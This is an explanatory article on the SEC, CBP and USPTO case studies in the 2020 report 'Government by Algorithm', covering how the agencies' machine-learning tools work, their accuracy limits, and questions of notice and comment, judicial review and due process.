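# The agency case studies in "Government by Algorithm" (2020): enforcement, border control, patents and disability benefits

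## What the report is, who wrote it and how its cases were studied

*Government by Algorithm* (2020), by Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, is a study of how US federal agencies use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of it consists of case studies of single agencies, and four of these concern work that directly affects people and firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looks for fraud and insider trading in the financial markets, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks travellers and cargo at the border, the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines patent and trademark applications, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) decides who receives disability benefits. By 2019 all four were using or testing software that sorted, ranked or checked cases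 for their staff, though an official still made the final decision with most of these tools.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agencies' procedures and how to improve them, commissioned the report from researchers at Stanford University and New York University (NYU). Few people knew how agencies used AI beyond a few widely reported cases, and fewer had studied how agencies acquired it or oversaw its use. ACUS dates the commission to 2020, though the research was well under way in early 2019. The report came out on 18 February 2020, according to Stanford Law School's *Government by Algorithm* page. Its three parts are a survey of AI use at 142 agencies, seven case studies, and an analysis of the legal and policy questions the cases raise, including transparency, bias, hearing rights and the use of contractors.

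"Government by Algorithm" has four lead authors. David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho are law professors at Stanford, Catherine Sharkey is a law professor at NYU and a public member of ACUS, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then a justice of the Supreme Court of California. Each chapter also has its own named authors. Engstrom wrote the SEC chapter alone. Nitisha Baronia, Cristina Ceballos, Cuéllar and Ho wrote the CBP chapter, Ho and Derin McLeod wrote the SSA chapter, and Ho, Urvashi Khandelwal and Alex Yu wrote the USPTO chapter. The report gives its authors' views, which are not necessarily those of ACUS.

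In the SEC chapter, Engstrom cites work by Cassandra Handan-Nader, a political scientist now at NYU who was not an author of the report or a contributor to it. She and Ho had developed a way to use satellite images to find large livestock farms, which have a higher risk of breaking environmental law. Engstrom offers this method as an example of how enforcement tools could develop. Her CV (Handan-Nader 2026) lists that research and fellowships at the Stanford laboratory that Ho directs, but no role in the report.

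### Enforcement, adjudication and the right to a hearing

Two of the four agencies, the SEC and CBP, do enforcement, which means finding and acting against those who break the rules an agency administers. The other two do adjudication, which means deciding on one person's or firm's claim, licence or right. The USPTO decides patent applications, and the SSA decides claims for benefits. American administrative law classes even enforcement decisions as a form of adjudication, but Engstrom and colleagues mostly keep to the everyday distinction.

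The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the US statute that governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and how courts review those actions. Its main procedure for making rules is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. Agencies usually don't have to do this for matters of internal management. Several of the case studies involve the question of whether a program that steers thousands of decisions is internal management or effectively a rule.

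Agency adjudications differ in whether the person gets a hearing and what kind. Formal adjudication under the APA resembles a trial. An administrative law judge typically presides. The judge is an agency employee, but the law keeps the role separate from the agency's investigators and prosecutors. The parties may submit evidence but may not speak to the judge privately, and the judge must decide based only on the record of the case. In 2017 federal agencies employed 1,931 administrative law judges, 86% of them at the SSA.

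Other adjudications involve a hearing with evidence because some other law requires one, but without the full set of APA protections. An inventor who appeals the refusal of a patent gets this kind of hearing. Most decisions, perhaps as much as 90% of all federal adjudication, involve no such hearing. The first examination of a patent application is one example. The examiner has to search earlier patents and publications, so the record stays open, and the applicant replies in writing to rounds of written objections. Lawyers call the three groups Type A, Type B and Type C. The differences matter for software because a tool that brings in outside information fits easily into a patent search but much less easily into a hearing where the judge may look only at the record.

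Due process is the constitutional duty to give notice and a fair chance to be heard before government takes away a protected interest. Courts enforce it from outside an agency. Engstrom and colleagues also describe "internal" due process, meaning checks that arise within an agency, as when investigators insist on knowing why a tool has marked a firm as high risk before they act on it. The law generally requires an agency to give reasons when it acts against someone's rights, but the models that predict best are often the hardest to explain.

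### Machine learning in federal agencies in 2019

For the survey, the team started with an ACUS directory of roughly 300 agencies, bureaus and offices. They dropped nearly all those with fewer than 400 employees, as well as 21 military and intelligence bodies, about which reliable public information is hard to get. That left 142 agencies. Between January and August 2019, they searched the web for each agency's name together with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", searched the agency's own site for the same terms, and checked the results against an existing database of government algorithms. They also tried sending officials a questionnaire, but judged the web search more reliable.

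The team counted a "use case" wherever an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, machine learning for a core function. They excluded pure research, ordinary statistics and older "expert systems", in which specialists write the rules by hand. Agencies' descriptions were sometimes so thin that the team had trouble telling whether a tool used machine learning.

On this count 64 agencies, or 45%, had planned, piloted or used machine learning, in 157 use cases. The 45% includes agencies that had only expressed an interest in building a tool as well as agencies that ran one every day, and only 53 of the 157 use cases (33%) were fully deployed. The top ten agencies in the report's table account for 77 use cases, about half the total. (The report's text puts the concentration higher, at 70% of use cases in 7% of agencies, which roughly fits the other figures only if whole departments count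 as single agencies.) The four case-study agencies are not typical, because all of them were among the heaviest users. The SEC had ten use cases, the SSA seven, the USPTO six and CBP four.

Agency staff had built 53% of the tools. Commercial contractors supplied 33%, and the remaining 14% came from collaborations with universities and other outside groups or from public competitions. The in-house share surprised the authors somewhat, because much of the earlier writing had assumed that governments buy their algorithms. Among the four agencies, the SEC and the SSA developed their main tools internally, CBP relied heavily on contractors, and the USPTO did both.

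Nearly 71% of the use cases relied on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as past filings labelled by whether the agency later pursued the firm. In unsupervised learning, the model finds patterns in data without known answers and can, for instance, pick out a trader whose behaviour is unusual. The computer scientists on the team also graded each use case for technical sophistication and rated only 12% as high. Logistic regression, a long-established formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, ranked low on their scale, while deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, ranked high.

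They could not grade 61% of the cases because the public documents did not describe the method in enough detail. Some of the descriptions read more like marketing. The authors warn that the grades should be treated with caution, since reasonable people can disagree about them and the available documents probably lean towards older technology. The 61% is arguably the more important figure for accountability, because in most cases a citizen could not have found out what sort of model an agency was using. All these figures are from 2019, and the authors wrote that the picture had surely changed at numerous agencies during their work.

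### How the team made the case studies

The case studies were meant to address this shortage of public detail. The authors spoke to officials in meetings, site visits and phone calls, held a roundtable at NYU in February 2019, and combined what they heard with public documents. The work began with a course in the winter of 2019. At least 28 students from Stanford and NYU enrolled and worked in teams that combined law and computer science. Five of them (Baronia, Ceballos, McLeod, Khandelwal and Yu) are credited as authors in the chapters on CBP, the SSA and the USPTO.

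The researchers learned more about some agencies than others. SEC staff told Engstrom what data the agency's tools used and what type of model processed it. The account of CBP rests more on inference, because the agency's contractors guard their designs. The chapter's authors pieced the technology together from contract records, company press releases and files that a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had put online. They often had to write that a system "likely" works or "seems to" work in a certain way.

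The authors did not test any of the tools. The error rates and time savings in the chapters often come from the agencies, and the authors could not always learn how an agency had arrived at its figures. Some of their most helpful informants had built or championed the software, so they knew it well but were not neutral judges of it. The selection of cases also favors tools likely to look good, because the authors looked for use cases that were "especially impactful or promising". The chapters give a good account of how the tools worked and what officials wanted from them, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the tools performed.

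Three of the seven case studies fall outside enforcement and adjudication. One covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tried to extract safety warnings from reports of harm to patients who had taken a drug. Another covers software for analyzing large numbers of public comments on proposed rules at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and complaints at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A consulting firm working for an outside group, Broadband for America, did the FCC analysis, so that example is not really government AI. The last covers the Postal Service's trials of self-driving delivery vehicles and long-haul trucks, all with a person on board.

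The FDA pilot helps explain why these tools are hard to judge. Measuring a model's accuracy requires ground truth, the correct answers against which to check its output. FDA analysts took reports of liver failure from 1997 to 2018 and trained several models to predict which of them involved a serious outcome, such as death. The analysts had ground truth because the reports themselves recorded the outcome. The best model was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. It caught 91% of the serious outcomes and missed the other 9%, which were false negatives. It also wrongly flagged 4.9% of the reports without a serious outcome, which were false positives.

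That result looks strong, but FDA officials judged the outputs not accurate enough to deploy. The text of the reports is technical and uneven, and missing a danger can lead to deaths. A deeper problem was that the FDA wanted to know which drugs cause liver failure, and even accurate predictions could not show that. Practically every report in the database describes something that went wrong, and the database does not record how many people took the same drug and stayed well. A drug may appear often simply because many patients take it. In a second pilot, FDA scientists and Stanford researchers tried a more modest task, ranking reports so that safety staff could read the most informative ones first. Engstrom and colleagues thought this was the more promising use.

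Enforcement agencies often lack ground truth altogether, which leaves them worse off than the FDA in that respect. The SEC knows which traders it has caught but not which others broke the law, so nobody can count the false negatives of a tool that looks for insider trading.

Even a model with a good score may lead to bad decisions once people start to work with it. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong, and busy officials with quotas are especially prone to it. As a remedy, "Government by Algorithm" proposes benchmarking, in which staff decide a random set of cases without the tool so that the agency can compare results with and without it. The people affected by a decision may also game a known algorithm by changing what they file or show to get a better result. For example, an investment adviser might leave out of a disclosure form the phrases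 that a fraud detector looks for. Fear of gaming gives an agency a defensible reason to keep a tool's workings secret, especially in enforcement, where those under scrutiny have the most to gain from learning them.

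## Choosing whom to investigate: the Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC receives financial statements, some of them hundreds of pages long, from more than 7,000 companies. It also polices trading in those companies' shares and the conduct of investment advisers, yet it brings only hundreds of enforcement actions a year. The four tools that Engstrom and colleagues studied help staff decide where to look first, but none can open a case without a person.

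### The four tools

The Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA) is a dashboard of some 200 measures of companies' financial reporting, which the SEC uses to look for accounting fraud. One part uses a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to identify companies that may be manipulating their reported earnings. The SEC trained the model on past filings, using past enforcement actions and restatements (later corrections to published earnings) as signs of misconduct. Enforcement staff read its predictions alongside the other measures and decide whether to investigate further. The press nicknamed an early version "RoboCop", although people always had to interpret its results.

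The Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System (ARTEMIS) looks for people who repeatedly trade on inside information. It combines years of trading records with data on account holders so staff can follow many traders across many companies, as Michael Piwowar, then an SEC commissioner, explained in a talk covered by New England Biz Law Update (2018).

The process starts with the 8-K, a public form that a company must file when something important happens outside the normal reporting calendar, such as a takeover bid or the dismissal of its chief executive. Software counts the words in these forms and sorts the forms by type of event, and a supervised model picks out events that may deserve a closer look. If an examiner suspects insider trading, staff send brokers a "bluesheet" request for records of who traded the stock, when and at what price. The main ARTEMIS model,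 which is unsupervised, then compares the trades with the trader's own history and with the records from every earlier request. Someone who normally holds index funds but bets heavily on a biotechnology company just before the FDA approves its drug would stand out. Investigators then take over the case.

The Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System (ATLAS) uses the same bluesheet records to look for first-time insider traders. SEC staff designed about six features by hand, which may include how often the person trades that stock, how large the trade was compared with their other trades, and how soon the announcement followed. The model is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around one group of examples and flags new cases that fall outside it. The SEC trains it on traders who lost money and applies it to traders who made money. The assumption is that honest winners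 behave much like losers over time, so a winner who falls outside the boundary is suspicious and worth investigating.

Engstrom and colleagues call ATLAS supervised, but that description is debatable because its training data don't identify illegal trades. The only label is whether a trader made or lost money, which the SEC uses to choose the training examples. Specialists more often treat the method as anomaly detection. *Hermes_AI*, a dissertation at George Washington University, uses the method as a benchmark for a new unsupervised detector. ATLAS has learned how losing traders behave, so it finds unusual trades, which may have innocent explanations.

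The Form ADV Fraud Predictor analyzes the form in which investment advisers describe their business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record each year. Software converts the form to plain text. A topic model then finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without anyone choosing the topics in advance, and scores each form by how closely it fits each group. These scores go into a random forest, together with information that staff gathered in interviews and site visits. The SEC trained the forest on advisers it had previously referred to its enforcement division. The model ranks each current adviser as high, medium or low priority, and staff receive the high-priority names with a rough account of which features most affected the ranking.

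### What limits their accuracy

ARTEMIS and ATLAS work only with trading data that the SEC has already requested. Each request reflects an examiner's suspicion, so the records cover a small, nonrandom part of the market. Comparing traders within this pool of suspects can make an honest trader look unusual or an insider trader look normal. The data can also be wrong. In 2016 the SEC fined Citigroup $7 million for 2,382 faulty bluesheets it submitted between 1999 and 2014.

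CIRA and the Form ADV tool have a different weakness, because they learn from past enforcement. An undetected violator can easily appear in the training data as an honest filer. If investigators once concentrated on small firms, the model would learn to rate small firms as risky, and the SEC would send more examiners to them. The examiners would find more violations there, which would reinforce the pattern in the data used to train the next version. Researchers have described this feedback loop in predictive policing, where a model can lead police to keep patrolling the same neighbourhoods regardless of the underlying crime rate.

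The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can partly address this problem because it has historically audited some taxpayers at random. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020), a follow-up to the ACUS study, says the SEC has no comparable data. It also mentions a remedy from policing research, retraining the model only on arrests it had not predicted.

More trading data would help with the first weakness but leave much of the second. *Detecting Insider Trading in the Era of Big Data and Machine Learning* used account-level transactions across its full sample, but it had to base its picture of a typical insider trader on existing regulatory actions. The outliers it found earned significantly higher returns than a random sample of traders, which is suspicious but does not prove that they broke the law.

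Wrongdoing also changes, and Engstrom and colleagues give the example of tax shelters. Once an agency learns to recognise one scheme, advisers design another, and a model trained on the old scheme will find the new one only if the two are similar enough. An agency therefore has to keep updating its models, and to do that well it needs a random sample of cases, including innocent ones.

The SEC had some evidence that its tools worked. In a back-test, which runs a model on past cases, ATLAS identified all or nearly all proven instances of insider trading. But a test on proven cases cannot count the violations a tool misses among those never proven. This one also did not count honest traders wrongly flagged, so a tool that flagged every trader would have received a perfect score.

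Staff in one regional office also checked how often examinations confirmed the problems that the Form ADV tool flagged, but Engstrom and colleagues give no figure. To learn which cases the tool misses and how often it flags honest advisers, the agency would have to examine a random set of advisers without the tool's help, as in the benchmarking that they propose.

ARTEMIS is a project of the SEC's Analysis and Detection Center, a group of specialists with quantitative skills, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading* (2019). Taipei Times (2016) reported that the centre's analysis had led to nine insider trading cases by November 2016, about 7% of those the SEC had filed since 2014. One defendant, a plumber named Gary Pusey, had pleaded guilty in May 2016. Data analysis can therefore start a successful case, but these figures don't show how many leads failed to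 produce one.

### Why the threshold is a policy choice

A model that sorts people into risk groups usually gives each person a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough for staff to act on. In the following invented example, 10,000 advisers file a form and 100 of them are breaking the law.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violators caught | 80 | 50 |
| Violators missed | 20 | 50 |
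| Honest advisers flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 34% |

Most flags are wrong at either threshold because honest advisers outnumber violators by 99 to 1, even though the model flags only 5% of honest advisers at the low threshold and 1% at the high one. Lowering the threshold catches 30 more violators and puts 396 more honest advisers under suspicion, or about 13 for each extra violator. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a violator does and how much an investigation harms an honest firm. Better statistics would help the SEC estimate both harms, but the agency would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

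A back-test would not help the SEC choose between the two thresholds either. If the SEC had already proved 40 of the 100 violations, and the model caught all 40 at both thresholds, both would get a perfect score.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that setting the threshold may be exactly the kind of decision on which an agency should seek notice and comment, because it requires this weighing of social costs. They add that a high threshold leaves less room for human judgement. In the example, the high threshold flags 149 advisers, and staff may never look at the other 9,851. At a threshold of zero, the tool would flag everyone, and staff would again choose for themselves. Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that this argument assumes staff pay little attention to advisers the tool did not flag.

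It's hard to predict whether a court would require notice and comment for such a tool. One test is whether the policy binds the agency's staff. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that its model for predicting levels of hazardous waste was only one of many tools it used. The federal appeals court in Washington still held that the model was a rule and needed notice and comment. But in 2007 the same court refused to treat EPA agreements with livestock farms as a rule, even though the agency had promised to hold off on enforcement. SEC staff were free to ignore their tools, which would make a challenge harder to win.

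Engstrom and Ho doubt that publishing an enforcement tool for comment would be wise, even if the law allowed it, because doing so could weaken the tool more than it improves it. The SEC could avoid some of this problem by asking the public only about the tool's errors. People don't need to know which phrases the model looks for to judge how many honest firms the agency should be willing to investigate for each violator it catches.

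There are also reasons to doubt how much the procedure achieves. In *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, Murillo and Wagner (2021) studied models behind environmental and public health rules, which do go through notice and comment and can end up in court. They chose these rules as one of the areas where the law should be best able to keep algorithms accountable. Even here, they document how complex models can hide subjective choices and the decisions that frame a policy.

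### What courts can review

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. Prisoners facing execution had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, and the FDA had refused. The exceptions to this presumption are narrow. One applies where Congress has ordered an agency to enforce a law and set a standard for doing so. An investor who thinks that an SEC tool overlooks a certain kind of fraud therefore probably could not successfully challenge it in court.

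Under *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), a firm that the tool wrongly flags generally can't challenge the agency's decision to start a case until the case is over. If the firm wins, the court has nothing left to correct, and legal costs do not count as an injury. If it loses, a court may well treat a flaw in how the agency selected it as harmless. Engstrom and Ho conclude that neither outcome is likely to lead to regular review of the tools.

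Software might weaken the case for shielding enforcement decisions from judicial review. Courts stay out of them partly because the decisions depend on many small judgements by many investigators and so are hard to reconstruct. A model has to encode at least some of the agency's priorities in a form that others can examine. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that this could give judges the "focal point" they have lacked, and so make enforcement more open.

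This argument depends on why the Supreme Court ruled as it did. If the justices were deferring to the agency's expertise in using limited resources, putting its priorities into code changes little. If they were worried that nobody could work out the agency's reasons, code may help, but a complicated text model may be even harder to follow than an investigator's notes. Engstrom and Ho point out that courts could end up reviewing the clearer tools while the most opaque ones stayed protected from review. That would give agencies a reason to prefer opaque tools. The Form ADV model also changes as the SEC adds new referrals to its training data, so a court might review a version the agency no longer uses.

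### Gaming and the demand for reasons

Disclosing how a tool works would encourage firms to game it. Engstrom and colleagues warn that a large investment bank could have its computer scientists work out what triggers the Form ADV tool and adjust its disclosures. Small advisers could not do this, so enforcement might fall more heavily on them even if they broke the law no more often than large firms. They present this as a risk, not something they observed. Such gaming would be hard to detect because a firm that gamed the tool successfully would look like an honest one.

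The SEC could make the model harder to game by making it more complex, changing it regularly or adding some randomness, but each of these defences also makes the model harder to explain. A simpler model with fewer inputs is easier for a firm or a judge to check. It may also be less accurate, in which case the SEC would investigate honest firms more often and waste more of its staff's time. "Government by Algorithm" does not measure how much accuracy the SEC would lose.

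Much of the pressure for explanation came from inside the agency. SEC technologists said that a bare "high risk" rating, based on dozens of pages of disclosure, often failed to persuade investigators, who wanted to know which part had caused it. Because investigators could refuse to use the tools, the technologists had to build explanations into the models. This is the study's clearest example of internal due process.

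Still, the explanations were limited. Investigators wanted to know why a particular adviser got a high score, but the Form ADV tool used Gini importance, which normally measures only how much each feature matters across the whole random forest. Investigators' demands for reasons also do not help an adviser who never learns that a model was involved.

Some critics think that automation threatens the reason for having expert agencies. Christopher Walker, reviewing "Government by Algorithm" in Jotwell, quotes Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's objection that agencies are handing power to systems in which they have no expertise and which "foreclose discretion, individuation, and reason-giving almost entirely". That description fits the SEC of 2019 poorly, since its own staff built the tools and investigators kept their discretion. But Engstrom and Ho note that SEC officials could make the tools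 mandatory or base decisions mainly on their output, which would reduce the investigators' leverage. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues for developing an "internal law" of administrative algorithms, which would secure such checks more reliably than the habits of sceptical staff.

### Developments since 2020

The largest change to the SEC's data is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US stocks and options. The SEC approved the plan in 2016, and its staff expected about 58 billion records a day. Engstrom and colleagues thought that access to the database could make ARTEMIS and ATLAS substantially more accurate, because the tools could compare a trader with the whole market. Even a complete record of trading, however, would not establish which trades were illegal. Brokers began reporting to the database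 in 2020. In February 2025 the SEC exempted them from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, so investigators may have to ask a broker who made a suspicious trade.

ACUS returned to the subject in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, which its members adopted on 12 December 2024. It recommends best practices for agencies that use AI and predictive analytics in enforcement, and acknowledges the concern that such tools may displace human judgement. ACUS can only advise, so the SEC does not have to follow the recommendation.

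The SEC's draft strategic plan for 2026–2030 contains only a brief commitment to the "responsible" use of AI and does not explain what that means in practice, according to Cohen Milstein's *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market*. Cohen Milstein is a law firm that wants the SEC to use AI more and argues that the agency already has the legal authority to do so.

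## Matching faces and searching for earlier inventions: Customs and Border Protection and the Patent Office

Much of the software in the CBP and USPTO case studies performs the same basic task of finding close matches. An airport officer checks whether a traveller is the person shown in the passport, a patent examiner checks whether anyone has already described an invention, and a trademark attorney checks whether a new logo looks too much like a registered one. The software turns the face, text or logo into a vector, a long list of numbers, and finds the stored vectors closest to it. Developers train face models to produce similar vectors for two photos of the same person, even when the lighting differs. A text model can do the same for two descriptions of the same invention that share few words.

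A patent examiner can read as far down a ranked list as time allows, but a border check requires a yes or no. CBP therefore has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold leaves more travellers unmatched with their own photos (false negatives), while a looser one matches more of them to someone else's (false positives).

### How the Traveler Verification Service works

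CBP began taking biometric data, mainly fingerprints, from some arriving non-citizens in 2004. It later tested iris scans and mobile fingerprint readers, but chose facial recognition for the program it launched in 2017. Engstrom and colleagues explain that iris scanners often failed to capture an image, while the government already held passport and visa photos of many travellers. CBP obtained decades of passport photos from the State Department without asking the citizens pictured for consent.

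CBP calls its matching system the Traveler Verification Service. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the CBP rule that now governs the program, describes how the system works. Before an international flight, the airline sends CBP the passenger list. CBP gathers photos of the passengers from passport, visa and immigration applications and from earlier border crossings, and converts each photo into a vector. These vectors form the "gallery" for that flight. A camera at the arrivals booth or departure gate then takes a live photo, and the software searches the gallery for the same face.

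If the software finds a match, an arriving traveller goes on to the officer's questions and a departing one boards. If it doesn't, an officer or gate agent checks the passport by hand, and an officer may also take fingerprints. When a departing traveller doesn't match, the system also alerts CBP's enforcement team, which may decide to inspect the traveller. Pedestrians at a land border aren't on a passenger list, so the software compares the live photo with the one in the traveller's document.

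Searching a small gallery is faster and produces fewer false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. With a gallery of 300 passengers, the chance of a false match for any one traveller is about 0.03%. With a database of 100 million photos, the same software would produce about 100 false matches for each face searched. CBP's error rates are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of police searches of large databases, even if the police use the same software.

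CBP also uses its Automated Targeting System to rate the risk posed by people, vehicles and cargo crossing the border. The agency has denied using machine learning to score passengers, but Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how the ratings work.

### How accurate the matching is

The CBP chapter of "Government by Algorithm" gives no error rate for face matching. CBP could not explain failures in a test of iris scanning, and an internal CBP report said the "proprietary technology" prevented staff from identifying the cause. Bloomberg Law reported that the contractor could not explain them either, and that CBP then dropped its plan to use iris scans.

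Most of the later figures on face matching come from CBP. The agency requires the system to match at least 97% of the travellers the program covers and to falsely match no more than 0.1%. In the 2025 rule, CBP estimated that the system matches 98% or more and falsely matches 0.02%. At those rates, about four passengers on a flight of 200 would need a manual check, and about one traveller in 5,000 would match someone else's photo.

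CBP also supports the 98% figure with a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that tests face-recognition software. But NIST tested many companies' products, and their false negative rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, so accuracy depends heavily on which product an agency buys. According to CBP, its supplier ranks in the top five in most categories of NIST's latest tests. A 2021 NIST study of flight boarding also found the technology good enough for CBP's purposes, but it used computer simulations and could not measure performance at a crowded gate.

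In September 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the system had correctly identified over 90% of departing travellers in operational tests at airports, exceeding CBP's accuracy goal. The system missed a separate goal of photographing 97% of travellers, because airlines did not consistently photograph everyone. HSToday listed camera outages and incorrectly configured systems among the causes.

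Missed photos can leave more departures unconfirmed than failed matches do. If gate staff photograph 80% of passengers and the software matches 98% of those photos, CBP confirms only 78% of departures. By July 2022 CBP officials planned to drop the photo goal, according to HSToday's *GAO Says CBP Needs to Expand Facial Recognition Program Awareness*. They pointed out that airlines take part voluntarily and that CBP lacks the staff to monitor every gate.

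Many early face-recognition systems made more errors on darker skin, though vendors had significantly narrowed the gap by 2020. CBP tested whether age, sex or nationality affected its match rates and found no measurable difference. Because it does not record race, it used nationality as a substitute, which works poorly for countries with racially mixed populations, such as the United States or Brazil. A test of match rates would also show if members of a group often failed to match, but it could miss a tendency to confuse them with each other. NIST found some products with no detectable demographic difference in such false positives, so a careful buyer may be able to avoid that problem.

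Some travellers fail to match for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. A first-time visitor who doesn't need a visa may have no photo in the government's files, and an error in the passenger list can leave someone out of the gallery. CBP says a failed match should lead only to a manual check, and that it never decides on entry from face matching alone. It also acknowledges that mismatches have caused improper delays and other harm to some travellers, who can complain to a DHS redress office.

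### Opting out and keeping the photos

US citizens may refuse the photo and ask staff to check their passport instead, but few do. Engstrom and colleagues cite an audit of 12 flights on which only 16 passengers declined. Passengers may not mind the photo, or many may not have known they could opt out, since CBP at first failed to make that clear.

Airport privacy signs were sometimes wrong or missing. In September 2019, one sign at the Las Vegas airport gave the limit for keeping citizens' photos as 14 days and another gave the correct limit, 12 hours, according to VentureBeat's *GAO audit finds pervasive problems with U.S. airport facial recognition program*. A third gate had used face matching for about two months without any privacy sign. GAO reported in 2022 that CBP had since completed the information on its notices. Even so, the 2025 rule acknowledges complaints from citizens that staff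 sent them for extra inspection, or told them they could not board, because they had declined face matching.

Non-citizens have no right to opt out, and the government keeps their photos much longer. CBP sends the photos to a DHS database that holds certain records for up to 75 years. Airlines must delete the photos they take as soon as they send them to CBP. More than 20 airlines were taking part by May 2020, but GAO found that CBP had checked only one for compliance with its privacy rules. By January 2024 CBP had completed 14 assessments of its partners and found none keeping photos in breach of the rules. CBP's own cybersecurity has failed at least once, during a 2019 biometric pilot, and the DHS inspector general reviewed the incident.

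### Notice and comment, eight years late

CBP launched face matching without notice and comment. In 2011, the federal appeals court in Washington had held that the Transportation Security Administration needed notice and comment before using body scanners at airports, because the decision to adopt them was a binding rule. Engstrom and colleagues suggest the same could be true of face matching. Both programs changed what the government asks of ordinary passengers, so they are hard to describe as internal management.

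CBP had some possible defences for not asking for public comments. The APA exempts military and foreign affairs from this requirement, and lets agencies skip it when it would be impractical or unnecessary. CBP could cite a 2017 executive order, which told the government to speed up biometric tracking at the border, as evidence of urgency. Even then, it would probably have had to publish a rule with a short explanation of why it had not asked for comments. Its position was weakest for US citizens, because Congress had repeatedly ordered the collection of biometrics from foreign nationals but had never clearly authorised face recognition for citizens.

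DHS finally proposed a rule in November 2020 and received 320 comments, most of them opposed. CDT (2021), a civil liberties group, argued that the expansion was unjustified because CBP's pilot had not resolved concerns about inaccuracy, bias and privacy. The program kept growing while DHS considered the comments. By July 2022, according to GAO, CBP was using face matching at every airport with international arrivals and at 32 airports for departures.

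The final rule appeared on 27 October 2025, with no substantive changes to the proposal, and took effect on 26 December. It allows CBP to photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country, including children under 14 and adults over 79, whom the earlier regulations exempted. It also removes a cap that had limited pilot programs for departures to 15 airports and seaports. CBP now uses face matching for all commercial air arrivals, as well as for arrivals by sea and on foot. It expects to cover departures at all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years, and is still working out how to check people in vehicles.

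The comments did not change the rule, but the procedure produced information missing from the 2020 chapter. CBP had to respond publicly to questions about error rates and bias. It also estimated that the program costs about $120 million a year and saves travellers and the agency about $50 million, but could not quantify the security benefits. If CBP had published this analysis in 2017, the public could have commented before the government bought the cameras.

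### Searching for earlier inventions

The USPTO received 643,349 patent filings in 2018 and had 8,185 patent examiners, who spent an average of 19 hours on each application. Applicants waited an average of 15.8 months for a first response. The agency hoped that AI would shorten the wait and reduce the number of patents it granted by mistake.

Each application is first classified under one or more of over 250,000 codes, which are arranged in a hierarchy. The physics section, for example, contains a class for measuring instruments, with separate subclasses for measuring length, distance and volume. The codes determine which group of examiners handles the application and where they search for earlier inventions. In a 2016 GAO survey cited in "Government by Algorithm", 75% of examiners said they had come across misclassified applications.

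A contractor assigns the codes, apparently using a supervised model alongside human experts. The model learns from the experts' earlier decisions and predicts an application's codes from its text and drawings. When the coding scheme changes, the experts have to relabel old applications before the model can learn the new codes.

The examiner then searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents, publications or public uses that can defeat a patent. In 2019 examiners mostly searched by keyword. They could easily see why a keyword search returned a document, but the search missed any document that used different words for the same thing.

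The USPTO built a tool called Sigma to improve on this. Sigma ranked results by giving more weight to words that were common in one document but rare in the whole collection. The agency never deployed it, because it made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient. Engstrom and colleagues give no figures and don't explain the difference, but computer scientists may have had a better idea of how to phrase a query for a ranked search. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this problem, because the results depended on who was using it.

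Trademark attorneys have a similar problem with images. USPTO staff label each logo by hand with some of over 4,000 design codes. The cat in Puma's logo, for example, falls under "Tigers and other large cats". The agency experimented with one deep learning model that suggests codes and another that ranks registered images by their similarity to a new logo. Performance was disappointing, partly because some codes had far more examples than others and the models had trouble with text inside logos. A better image search would still only partly answer the legal question of whether buyers are likely to confuse two marks, because that also depends on what each company sells.

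### What the examiner's notes reveal

Engstrom and colleagues see little risk to applicants' due process rights, because a human examiner reviews the evidence, makes the decision and gives reasons for a refusal. The APA requires reasons for the refusal but not necessarily for the classification or the search results. If the software finds an irrelevant document, the applicant can explain why it doesn't matter. A relevant document that the software misses is a bigger problem, because the applicant has little reason to look for it. Competitors then face a patent that the USPTO should not have granted.

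"Government by Algorithm" expresses more concern about internal due process. Examiners keep notes of their searches, which supervisors use to check their work and other examiners use when they handle related applications. Lawyers also use the notes in later disputes to judge how strong a patent is. A list of keywords shows fairly well what the examiner looked for and what they may have overlooked. If the examiner instead gives the whole application to a model, readers can learn much less from the notes about how good the search was.

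In October 2022 the USPTO introduced Similarity Search, which uses an application's text and codes to find similar US and foreign patent documents. Examiners can have it emphasise particular passages, words or codes. *Advance Notice of Change to the MPEP* (Hanlon, 2025), a memo that amends the examiners' manual, made the tool compulsory for plant patents and for utility patents, the kind that covers most inventions. Examiners must record the query and the documents it returned, not just that they used an AI tool.

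This still lets a supervisor check what the examiner entered, which passages they emphasised and which documents the search returned, but not why the model ranked one document above another or left one out. With a keyword search, a reviewer can usually work that out from the search terms.

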